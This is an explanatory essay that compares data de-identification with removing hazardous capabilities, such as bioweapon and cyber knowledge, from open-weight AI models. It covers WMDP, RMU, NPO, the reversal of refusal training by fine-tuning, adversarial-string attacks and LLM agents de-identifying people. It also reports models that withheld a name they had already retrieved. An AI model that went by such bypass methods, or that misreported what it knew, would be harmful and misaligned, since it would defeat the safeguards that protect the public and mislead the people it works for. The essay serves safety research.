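# Removing Dangerous Capabilities from AI Models Before Sharing Their Weights, Compared with De-identifying Data

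## De-identified microdata and the question for model weights

De-identification means removing the parts of a record that could show whom it is about, or making them less precise. Statistical offices, hospitals and data archives do this so that outsiders can study data on real people with less risk to those people. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem. Outside researchers and companies want their own copy of a model to examine or adapt, but someone else might use the same copy to help write malicious software or grow a pathogen. One proposal is to remove the hazardous capabilities from the model before sharing it, roughly as a statistical office removes the names from a census file. Capability removal is any method meant to make a model unable to do a specified hazardous task, rather than just likely to refuse it.

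The comparison needs care because de-identification has failed publicly several times. Agencies still use it, for reasons that are also relevant to AI models.

### Microdata and identifiers

Microdata are records about individual people, households or firms, with one row for each. A file of patient records is microdata, for example, but a table made from it that counts the diabetics in each county is not. Researchers want the file because they can use it to answer questions that the agency publishing the table didn't think of. But the agency has usually promised confidentiality to the people in the file. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton describe this conflict in *Five Safes*: public data are most valuable when they are widely shared, but sharing them without restriction would break the promise.

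Some fields in a record, such as names, addresses and social security numbers, can identify a person on their own. Specialists call these direct identifiers, and they are easy to delete. Quasi-identifiers, which are harder to deal with, are ordinary facts such as postcode, age, sex or occupation. Each fits thousands of people, but together they may fit only one. Unusual values can also identify people. Desai and colleagues give the example of a 109-year-old man living in Brussels, whom a curious reader could probably find without a name.

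In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that ZIP code (the US postcode), sex and full date of birth could together single out 87 per cent of the US population. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) call this result seminal in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. Two sexes, 365 birthdays and 80 birth years make 58,400 combinations. If a ZIP code has 10,000 residents, spread evenly at random over those combinations, about 84 per cent of them share their combination with nobody else there.

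To put a name to a unique record, an intruder needs a second list that gives the same facts alongside names. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Sweeney used public records this way to find the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a file without names. Joining two files on the facts they share is called a linkage attack. When the attack reveals whom a de-identified record is about, the record has been re-identified.

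### A small example of k-anonymity

A common measure of exposure to linkage is k-anonymity. A file is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k rows. An intruder who knows the quasi-identifiers of someone in the file then has at most a 1/k chance of picking the right row.

Suppose a clinic holds these eight invented records and has already deleted the names. The last two columns show what it plans to release in place of exact age and full postcode.

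| Row | Age | Postcode | Sex | Diagnosis | Age band | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4101 | F | asthma | 30–39 | 41 |
| 2 | 37 | 4107 | F | diabetes | 30–39 | 41 |
| 3 | 34 | 4103 | M | migraine | 30–39 | 41 |
| 4 | 39 | 4108 | M | asthma | 30–39 | 41 |
| 5 | 51 | 4202 | F | diabetes | 50–59 | 42 |
| 6 | 58 | 4209 | F | depression | 50–59 | 42 |
| 7 | 53 | 4205 | M | epilepsy | 50–59 | 42 |
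| 8 | 56 | 4204 | M | epilepsy | 50–59 | 42 |

As the records stand, every row has its own combination of age, postcode and sex, so k is 1. Ten-year age bands alone do not help, because all eight postcodes differ. If the clinic also cuts the postcodes to two digits, the rows fall into four pairs and k rises to 2. Someone who knows that a woman of 37 from postcode 4107 is in the file can then narrow her down to rows 1 and 2, but can only guess which is hers. In the terminology of *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022), the clinic has generalised two values, or made them less specific. It could also suppress one, or hide it completely. Removing the sex column would merge the pairs into two groups of four and raise k to 4, but nobody could then use the file to compare men with women.

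Rows 7 and 8 show a weakness in the measure. A neighbour of the 56-year-old man in postcode 4204 cannot tell which of the two rows is his, but both list epilepsy, so the neighbour learns his diagnosis.

Choosing k and deciding which columns count as quasi-identifiers both require judgement. Desai and colleagues suggest that a very cautious release might set k at ten and treat every categorical column as a possible identifier, while a file for licensed users might set k at three and consider only age, sex and detailed geography. They add that these numbers look more objective than they are, since each depends on guesses about what else the intruder knows and how much time he has.

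### Two procedures in American health law

American health privacy law turns these ideas into procedures that a hospital can follow. The US health department (HHS) describes two of them, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination, in its guidance on the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA).

Safe Harbor is a checklist of eighteen kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. Most are direct identifiers: names, telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, social security numbers, medical record numbers, health plan numbers, account numbers, licence numbers, vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses, IP addresses, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs. A catch-all item covers any other unique number, characteristic or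 code. The remaining two are places and dates. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and it may keep the year of a birth, admission or death but not the day or month. It must group all ages over 89 together. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining data to identify a patient.

Keeping only the birth year reduces the possible combinations of Sweeney's three facts from 58,400 to 160. At least 20,000 people share those 160 combinations, so each combination fits at least 125 people on average.

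Expert Determination replaces the list with a judgement. A person who knows the accepted statistical methods must conclude that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone using the file, alone or with other reasonably available information. That person must also document the analysis behind the conclusion. Unlike a checklist, the expert can take the particular file and its recipient into account. HHS acknowledges that some risk remains under either procedure.

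### Re-identification after release

A checklist works field by field, but in some files the data that makes the file useful also identifies people. The best-known example is Netflix, which published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a prize competition. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed that someone who knows only a little about a subscriber can easily find that subscriber's record, even if some of what they know is wrong. Using the Internet Movie Database as background knowledge, they identified the Netflix records of known users and uncovered those users' apparent political preferences. Deleting names or postcodes could not have prevented this, because the ratings themselves identified the subscribers.

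The attack required specialists and a purpose-built algorithm, which protected many other files. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that protection remains now that language models can run code by themselves. They drew pools of 1,000 Netflix users, gave an AI agent a few of one user's ratings, and asked it in plain language to find the matching record. Half of the ratings had been shifted by a star and all of the dates by up to three weeks. With eight ratings, the old algorithm and OpenAI's GPT-5 both succeeded about 99 per cent of the time. With only two, GPT-5 found 79.2 per cent of the users and the algorithm found between 56.0 and 60.2 per cent, depending on its settings. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found 53.3 per cent, so the advantage was specific to GPT-5. A pool of 1,000 is also far easier to search than Netflix's half a million.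 The gain in accuracy may matter less than the fact that nobody had to design an attack.

Agents can also work from ordinary prose, which older methods could not handle well. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and had an agent search the web for each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67 per cent), at a cost of between one and four dollars a profile. Nine out of ten of the names it offered were correct. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own CV are easier to find than most.

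In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested redaction against such agents. They generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people, so that they knew every correct answer, and ran fifteen configurations of current models on them. They then took a sample of the interviews whose subjects a model had identified, and masked the named entities (people, organisations, places and the like). At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3 per cent of the sample. These subjects all had a public presence on the web, and the figure counts a success by any one of several attackers, so it is weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary survey respondent.

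Jiang and colleagues provide a figure closer to the ordinary case. They ran clinical notes from a New York hospital through a standard de-identification tool, trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient from the remaining text, and matched the guesses against a list of all the patients. The best attack had a 0.34 per cent chance of identifying the right patient. That is about 37 times the best result from guessing the most common values, but it is still only about one patient in 300, even with the full patient list.

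So the risk from a de-identified file ranges from slight to severe, depending on who is in it and what other information about them is available. The risk also changes after release, even though the file stays the same. An agency that published a file in 2008 could not have tested it against the AI agents of 2026, and it cannot now recall the copies. Lermen and colleagues observe that earlier research had found withholding data like the Netflix ratings to be the only effective way to protect them. Statistical agencies have mostly preferred to put other protections around the data.

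### The Five Safes

In 2003 the UK Office for National Statistics considered a plan for a virtual laboratory in which academics could analyse confidential microdata under supervision. The plan was described under four headings, and a fifth, for the data themselves, was added within about five years. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces the framework's spread to statistical offices as far apart as Mexico and New Zealand.

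A data owner who uses the Five Safes considers five matters. Is this an appropriate use of the data (safe projects)? Can the owner trust the researchers to behave (safe people)? Does the place or system where they work limit unauthorised use (safe settings)? How much could the data reveal (safe data)? And could the published results give anyone away (safe outputs)? Green and Ritchie show how the answers might differ for three versions of one dataset:

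| Control | Open data | Licensed download | Controlled use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | none | some: online application | high: staff review each application |
| People | none | some: licence terms | high: compulsory training |
| Settings | none | some: online guidance | high: isolated computing environment |
| Outputs | none | none | high: staff check every result |
| Data | very high: full anonymisation | high: for example, little geographical detail | minimal: removal of direct identifiers |

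In the right-hand column, the owner does little more than delete names from the data, because trained people in a locked-down system can do limited damage with what remains. In the left-hand column, all the protection has to come from changes to the data. Green and Ritchie report, with some sympathy, the suggestion that safe data should be the residual, meaning that the owner first settles who needs the data, for what and where, and only then decides how much detail to remove. They acknowledge that sometimes the level of detail is set first and the other controls have to adjust to it.

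Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, criticize both the framework's vocabulary and its structure. They call "safe data" a misnomer because the other four headings would be redundant if data were safe outright, and they object that an agency can declare a file safe with no protection against re-identification at all. They would rather start with an attacker and estimate the chance that the attack succeeds. They also fault the framework for giving no preference to rigorous tools such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a release can reveal about any one person.

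Supporters compare the five headings to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, where more of one makes up for less of another. Culnane and colleagues also object to this trade-off, and think a house of cards is a more accurate comparison. For instance, a remote secure server protects the data only as long as the user does not record the screen, so a failure of "people" also causes "settings" to fail.

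Desai and colleagues had already answered the point about vocabulary when they wrote that safety "is a measure, not a state". The framework's proponents make the same point on its website, in *Using the Five Safes*, where they say that a solution need not be safe on every count as long as the combination makes for safe use. Green and Ritchie accuse Culnane and colleagues of attacking a straw man. The two camps are closer than they sound on the house of cards. Green and Ritchie also hold that the effect of a setting depends on the people in it, and they take this as a reason to judge the five together. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) proposes to avoid the dispute by treating the headings as conditions under which sharing is socially appropriate, rather than as terms in a risk score.

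The reply works for a supervised laboratory. It is much weaker for the left-hand column of the table, where every control but one is "none", so there are no controls to judge together. Desai and colleagues consider unrestricted release on the internet the only case in which a statistical office has to take hostile use seriously; researchers who break the rules elsewhere mostly do so by mistake or because the rules annoy them. Agencies publish open microdata sparingly. Bailie and Gong cite the US Census Bureau's public files from the American Community Survey, which contain samples of 1 or 5 per cent of the responses. Culnane and colleagues seem right that a single assessment at the time of release cannot be enough, given what people have since done to redacted text with language models.

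### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and it writes an answer by making one prediction after another. Each prediction takes billions of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers the program multiplies by. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the model, compares each prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can translate, write programs or explain chemistry, and everything it has learned is in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

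A clinic that wants to delete names from its data knows which column holds them. Model weights, however, are a very long list of unlabeled numbers, so a developer who wants to delete knowledge of nerve agents has to find out by experiment which changes work and what else they damage.

Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a deployed system, in which the model runs on the company's computers with the company's instructions, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring for misuse. The company can block a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines, where the company's filters and logs no longer apply. Open-weight models can also be highly capable. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five best configurations at naming people in Wen and Li's tests, level with the strongest proprietary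 systems. In terms of the Five Safes, open-weight release belongs in the left-hand column because the developer has no control over projects, people, settings or outputs, so any protection has to be in the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Like the original training, it makes slight adjustments to the model to reduce error, but it requires far less text and computing. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that it writes in the house style. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can fine-tune it on examples they choose.

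Developers use fine-tuning too, including to make their models refuse harmful requests. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on many such requests, each paired with a refusal, until it refuses similar requests it has not seen before. This changes how the model responds but leaves the underlying capability in place, and a person with the weights can fine-tune the model in the opposite direction, on examples in which it complies. This is like releasing a data file that still contains people's names, with a note asking users not to look at them.

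Wen and Li's experiments illustrate the difference between refusing to identify someone and being unable to, although they used written instructions rather than training. When the researchers told the models to respect privacy, the rate of correct identifications fell from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it in its searches.

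### Three jobs

De-identification does three things for a data owner, and each gives a test for an altered model (one that has been through capability removal).

De-identification lowers the harm if the data escape. Disks go missing and staff make mistakes; Desai and colleagues cite a 2015 newspaper count of one leak of confidential data every fortnight in the UK. A thief with a de-identified file has diagnoses without names and must still link the records to people, which may not succeed. For a model, the matching question is what someone gains by stealing the weights or downloading them with bad intent. If brief fine-tuning restores the hazardous capability, removing it has lowered the harm very little. Removal is still worthwhile, even if it is not permanent, when reversing it would take months of skilled work.

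De-identification also lets the data's owner relax other controls. An agency that has removed enough detail can replace supervised laboratory access with a licensed download, or put the file on the web. Removing capabilities from a model would serve the same purpose if the developer could reasonably give the altered model to people who should not have the original, or let researchers run it on their own computers without monitoring. This is a harder test than the one about theft, because the developer gives up a working protection and relies on the removal instead.

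De-identification also leaves the data useful, though less accurate. HHS accepts that every de-identification loses information, and the legal scholar Paul Ohm, whom Jiang and colleagues quote, went further, writing that data can be "either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both". Jiang and colleagues measured how well a model could tell which part of New York a patient lived in, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. The full notes gave 82.78, the de-identified notes 78.35, and the diagnosis alone 58.57. So even the diagnosis, which researchers can hardly do without, reveals a little about where a patient lives. Jiang and colleagues trace most of the risk to the other details that de-identification leaves in the notes because they seem harmless, such as a patient's hobby. Hazardous knowledge in a model may be just as hard to separate from useful knowledge, since pathogens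 and vaccines involve much of the same biology. An altered model has to keep enough of that biology for legitimate work. If outsiders are to use it to study the system that the public uses, it also has to behave enough like that system for their findings to apply to both.

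## Deciding which capabilities to remove

A hospital that follows HIPAA's Safe Harbor list can use its column headings to identify most of the data it must delete. Model weights have no such headings, so a developer can only list the tasks the altered model should fail and build tests for them. A hazardous skill that nobody thought to test may therefore remain in the model unnoticed.

### A target made of tests

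Two researchers at the AI company Reflection have put such a definition into symbols. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, require an altered model to meet two conditions at once:

$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0)\le\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a\in A(B),\ f\in F} M_f(\text{cast}(a(\theta)))\le\tau$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ₀ and θ | the weights of the intact model and of the altered model |
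| ΔU_retain | how much worse the altered model does at the skills it should keep |
| ε | the largest such loss the developer will accept |
| B | the attack budget: the examples, training steps, computing and skill that the developer assumes an attacker has |
| A(B) | all the attacks that fit within the budget |
| a(θ) | the weights after one of those attacks |
| cast | rounding the weights to the precision at which people will run the model |
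| F | all the formats in which someone might put a question, such as open questions or multiple choice |
| M_f | performance on the hazardous task, measured in format f |
| max | the highest score over every pairing of an attack with a format |
| τ | the highest score the developer will accept |

The altered model must keep nearly all of its useful skill, and its hazardous skill must not rise above the threshold under any affordable attack, however the model is prompted.

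The question formats matter because a model can fail one kind of question and pass another. In Proud and Fram's experiments, models that refused to name a country's capital usually revealed it when asked about candidate cities one at a time. Rounding matters because developers usually release a model's numbers with fewer digits than they used in training, which can erase a small edit. The attacker's computing budget has to be finite because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch.

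Suppose a developer scores an altered model on a scale where 0 is the score from random guessing and 100 is the intact model's score, and sets τ at 20. The scale is needed because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but only a quarter of four-choice questions. The scores below are invented.

| Attack | Open question | Four choices | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 9 | 15 |
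| Fine-tuning on 8 examples | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on 500 examples | 11 | 19 | 34 |

The average score is about 14, but the model fails because its worst score is 34. If the developer had planned for only eight examples, the worst score would have been 18 and the model would have passed.

The limits are also matters of judgement. Proud and Fram used the programming language Perl as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous skill. They required the model's success rate in each of two other languages, Python and Bash, to fall by less than 10 percentage points, and its prediction error on general text to rise by less than 0.05 nats. A rise of 0.05 nats means that the model gives each correct next piece of text about 5 per cent less probability on average. Their nominal goal for Perl was to halve the success rate, which is reasonable for an experiment but would be hard to justify if the skill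 were making nerve agents. Desai and colleagues warn that k looks more objective than it is, and the same applies to ε and τ.

Under k-anonymity, an agency that has chosen its quasi-identifiers can calculate k exactly by counting rows. A developer cannot run every attack that a given budget allows, so the worst score in the tests is only a lower bound on the true worst score. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) consider it an open problem to certify that a capability is absent, rather than that it failed to appear in tests. The formal target is closer to HIPAA's Expert Determination than to its checklist, because the target and Expert Determination both depend on a guess about what someone else could do.

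### WMDP as a measure of hazardous knowledge

To use the definition, a developer needs something to serve as M. For biology, researchers often choose WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues released in 2024. The questions are called a proxy because they concern knowledge related to weapons but are supposed to be harmless themselves, so that researchers can publish and experiment with them.

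*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, to study models trained without dangerous biological knowledge. Subject experts wrote its four-choice questions, which cover six topics: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and expanding access to such knowledge. WMDP-Bio also includes a forget set of 24,453 documents, with examples of what a model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep.

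A serious flaw of the multiple-choice format is that a model can score well above chance without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score about 25. They had stopped training their own models once these passed 50 per cent, only a few points higher.

Guessing can make a test score a poor measure of what a model knows. If a model scores 50 per cent and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows the answers to about a third of the questions. If it picks the longest answer instead, and that method works equally well on the questions it knows and the ones it doesn't, it knows only about 7 per cent. A developer could therefore remove nearly all of the knowledge and see little change in the score. The score could also drop because the edit disrupted the model's way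 of guessing, even though the model kept its knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions. For the first, they gave three other language models the answer choices without the questions and discarded every question that all three still got right, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the four choices together. Instead, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. This prevents the model from using comparisons between the options as a shortcut, but it excludes questions that need the comparison, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers.

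Even a perfect quiz would measure only part of a capability. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, while a real biological threat might also require a model to interpret images or operate tools. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company Thinking Machines reports that it tested Inkling, an open-weight model it released that year, for knowledge of dangerous subjects and for the ability to use that knowledge in realistic settings. A low WMDP score is good evidence that a model has lost certain facts, but weaker evidence that it could not help someone who supplies them.

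### Facts and skills

Some hazardous knowledge is specialised. A fact about one pathogen may appear in a few hundred technical papers and almost nowhere else, and a model can write good prose or reliable code without it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing documents works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. Removing documents seems to work less well for general tendencies such as toxic language, which do not depend on precise knowledge.

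Skills are harder than facts to classify as dangerous or harmless. Finding a flaw in a program requires knowing some specialised facts, but it mostly requires reading unfamiliar code, working out why it fails and writing something that makes it fail again, all of which programmers do every day. Proud and Fram also found that when they edited a model, its programming skill degraded differently from its knowledge of isolated facts.

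GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, shows how closely the two kinds of programming are connected. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), describes an "emergent cyber capability" that developed faster than the company expected. The model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so all of its gains come from later training. Z.ai reports results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, and ExploitBench tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks. Z.ai also reports results on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests more general computer work.

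| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 |

Accounts differ on how far GLM-5.3's cyber gains were a by-product of training it to code. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* says Z.ai did not train the model specifically for security, and that its skill appeared as it trained on longer and more varied software jobs. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) partly reconciles the two accounts. It says Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that the model's ability to exploit them then grew more than the company had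 intended. The article attributes that growth to rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities, which would make it less surprising.

"Emergent" may therefore describe the model's ability to build exploits, but it hardly describes its ability to find flaws. The benchmark scores cannot settle this, because the CyberGym score was already 77 and had less room to rise. But the capability itself is well documented. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits without human help. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks it first among open-weight models on a combined measure from the research organisation Epoch AI, at about the level the best closed models had reached half a year earlier.

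Z.ai got these gains without a new base model. This matters for capability removal because a developer who kept every hacking manual out of the original training data might still see some hacking skill appear later, during training on ordinary software work. To prevent that, the developer would have to weaken the model's debugging ability, which is much of what customers want from a programming model. This would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests.

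Thinking Machines makes a similar distinction in its stated research interests. It asks whether developers can reduce dangerous capabilities "that depend on specialized knowledge" by selecting training data or intervening afterwards, and calls this an active research question. So even for the more promising kind of capability, a company that favours open weights does not yet treat removal as reliable.

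Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling would add much to the risk from open-weight models that people could already download, and concluded that it probably would not. It did not consider this comparison sufficient, and also looked at whether Inkling might make a harmful capability easier to use. The comparison still affects which capabilities are worth removing. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, removing a weaker version of the same cyber skill from another model protects fewer people. With microdata, other publications usually make removal more valuable, because each list of names that someone else publishes gives an intruder more to link with the agency's file.

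### What a vaccine researcher would lose

Facts may be easier to separate than skills, but people with good intentions need many of the facts that could be misused. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of virology, which is needed to develop vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen.

If a developer removed all virology from a model, a vaccine researcher would no longer get reliable help with how a virus enters a cell, which of its parts the immune system recognises, or how those parts change over time. This knowledge helps researchers decide what a vaccine should contain and explain why an old one has stopped working. Some vaccines also use a harmless virus, called a viral vector, to carry genetic instructions into cells. Viral vectors are one of the six topics in WMDP-Bio. One of its sample questions, which a gene therapist might also ask, is which viral vectors can deliver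 genes efficiently to both dividing and non-dividing cells.

This loss can easily go unmeasured. To check that their models had kept harmless biology, O'Brien and colleagues used the high-school and college biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects. They left out its virology and medical genomics questions because these overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio. That makes sense in a study of whether removal works, but a model could lose all of its virology without lowering its score for retained skills. In the formal target, ε limits only the losses that somebody has decided to measure. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they took the existing benchmark as their target and did not try to settle which knowledge is acceptable for a model to keep.

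Data owners face the same conflict when a variable that analysts need also helps identify people. Deleting the sex column from the clinic's file would stop analysts from comparing men with women. Replacing exact ages with ten-year bands does less harm, because analysts can still study how illness varies with age. The nearest equivalent for a model would be to remove specialist virology and keep textbook biology. But the vaccine researcher needs the virology, much as someone studying infant development needs ages in months.

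Deleting a column from a dataset leaves the other columns unchanged, and anyone who opens the file can see that it is missing. By contrast, an edit meant to remove a model's knowledge of virology may also damage its knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and users may get no warning. Proud and Fram note that an edited model can keep producing plausible-looking code long after the code has stopped working. A vaccine researcher could likewise get plausible but wrong answers about a virus.

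With both data and models, what remains may be enough to reconstruct what was removed. Jiang and colleagues found that a diagnosis alone gives some indication of where a patient lives, so deleting the address does not remove all information about it. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a capable model might similarly infer removed knowledge by combining harmless facts the developer left in. Developers might therefore have to remove more from models that reason better.

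Some critics conclude that removal is futile because hazardous knowledge is too entangled with everything else to extract without harming general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that imperfect removal can still be useful, since most attackers have limited resources and many will give up if restoring the capability takes more effort. This is a good answer about attackers, but a weaker one for vaccine researchers, who lose the model's knowledge of virology whether or not a determined attacker can restore it.

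A narrower target might preserve more of the model's useful capabilities. Siddiqui and colleagues would forbid detailed operational guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, whatever the context, which covers far less than virology as a whole. Proud and Fram propose, but have not yet tested, disrupting the connections between the steps of a dangerous procedure while leaving the individual facts alone, since a biological or cyber attack requires many steps in sequence. This may run into the difficulty that GLM-5.3 illustrates, because carrying out a long series of steps is also a general skill that a vaccine laboratory needs.

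## Removing a capability after training

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to train it from scratch without the documents that teach it. Retraining whenever a test finds a new hazard would cost too much, so researchers try to alter the existing model instead, which they call unlearning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trace the idea to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which can oblige a company to delete one person's data from a system that has already learned from it. Ideally, the altered model would behave as if it had never seen the forget set, the data whose influence is to be removed.

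Most unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning. The developer assembles a forget set and a retain set, and writes a formula, called a loss, that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour on both. Fine-tuning then reduces this loss. Unlearning methods differ mainly in the loss they use.

### The RMU objective

The best-known method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* along with the WMDP questions. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for instance in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

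RMU works on a model's activations. A language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or part of one), a layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes it to the next layer. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but the activations depend on what the model is reading. RMU changes the weights so that hazardous text produces useless activations and other text produces the same activations as before:

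$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_{\theta_0}(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D_f and D_r | the forget set and the retain set |
| x, t and \|x\| | a text, a token in it, and the number of tokens in it |
| h_θ(t) | the altered model's activations for token t at one chosen layer |
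| h_θ₀(t) | the intact model's activations for the same token |
| u | a random direction of length 1, which stays fixed throughout |
| c | how far along that direction to push the activations |
| α | how much weight to give the retain set |

The first term is small when every token of hazardous text produces roughly the same meaningless activations, c·u, and the second is small when the activations for harmless text have hardly changed.

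Suppose each token had only two activations, instead of the thousands in a real model. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token from a virology paper starts at (1, 2), and its squared distance from the target is 5² + 6² = 61. A token from an encyclopedia article starts at (2, 1), where it should stay, so it initially adds nothing to the loss. After some training, the virology token has moved to (4, 6), a squared distance of 8 from the target. But the same weight changes have moved the encyclopedia token to (2.1, 1.2), a squared distance of 0.05 from where it started. With α at 100, the loss is now 8 + 100 × 0.05 = 13. The loss has dropped from 61, so by this measure the edit has gone well, although it has slightly damaged the model's processing of harmless text.

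Li and colleagues calculate the loss at one layer and change only the weights of that layer and the two before it. They chose an early layer because unusually large activations there are hard for later layers to process. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that the push lowers the model's confidence in each next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

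The test scores were impressive:

| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while the average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only a point or two. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent, more than the altered models did, so the edit may also have disrupted how they guess. But scores fell sharply in the MMLU subjects closest to the target, introductory virology and computer security, and a vaccine researcher would notice the loss in virology. This happened partly because Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, having found that text closer to the subject tended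 to teach the hazardous knowledge back.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was gone. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the altered model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. In fewer than 50 steps, an automated search found a string of text that made the original Yi-34B answer a hazardous question. After 2,500 steps on the altered model, the search had yielded only gibberish. Li and colleagues took the classifier result to suggest that RMU does not "merely mask" the information, but they acknowledged that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because the edit changes only three layers. They did not claim that RMU protects against later fine-tuning. A company that runs the model on its own computers can make unlearning the last change to the weights, but once a developer releases the weights, others can fine-tune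 them.

### Gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and circuit breaking

Gradient ascent is simpler than RMU. It reverses training, adjusting the weights to make the tokens of the forget set less probable. It has no natural stopping point, because the loss is the logarithm of a probability, which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues show that an example the model has already forgotten can continue to change the weights as much as before. Performance on everything else soon drops to zero and the model writes gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

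Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), weakens the push as an example fades. Let r be the probability that the altered model gives a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the intact model gives it. NPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Differentiating this shows that each example pushes the weights in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but with its force multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β at 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start, when r is 1. It is about 0.18 once the answer has become ten times less probable, and 0.02 once it has become a hundred times less probable.

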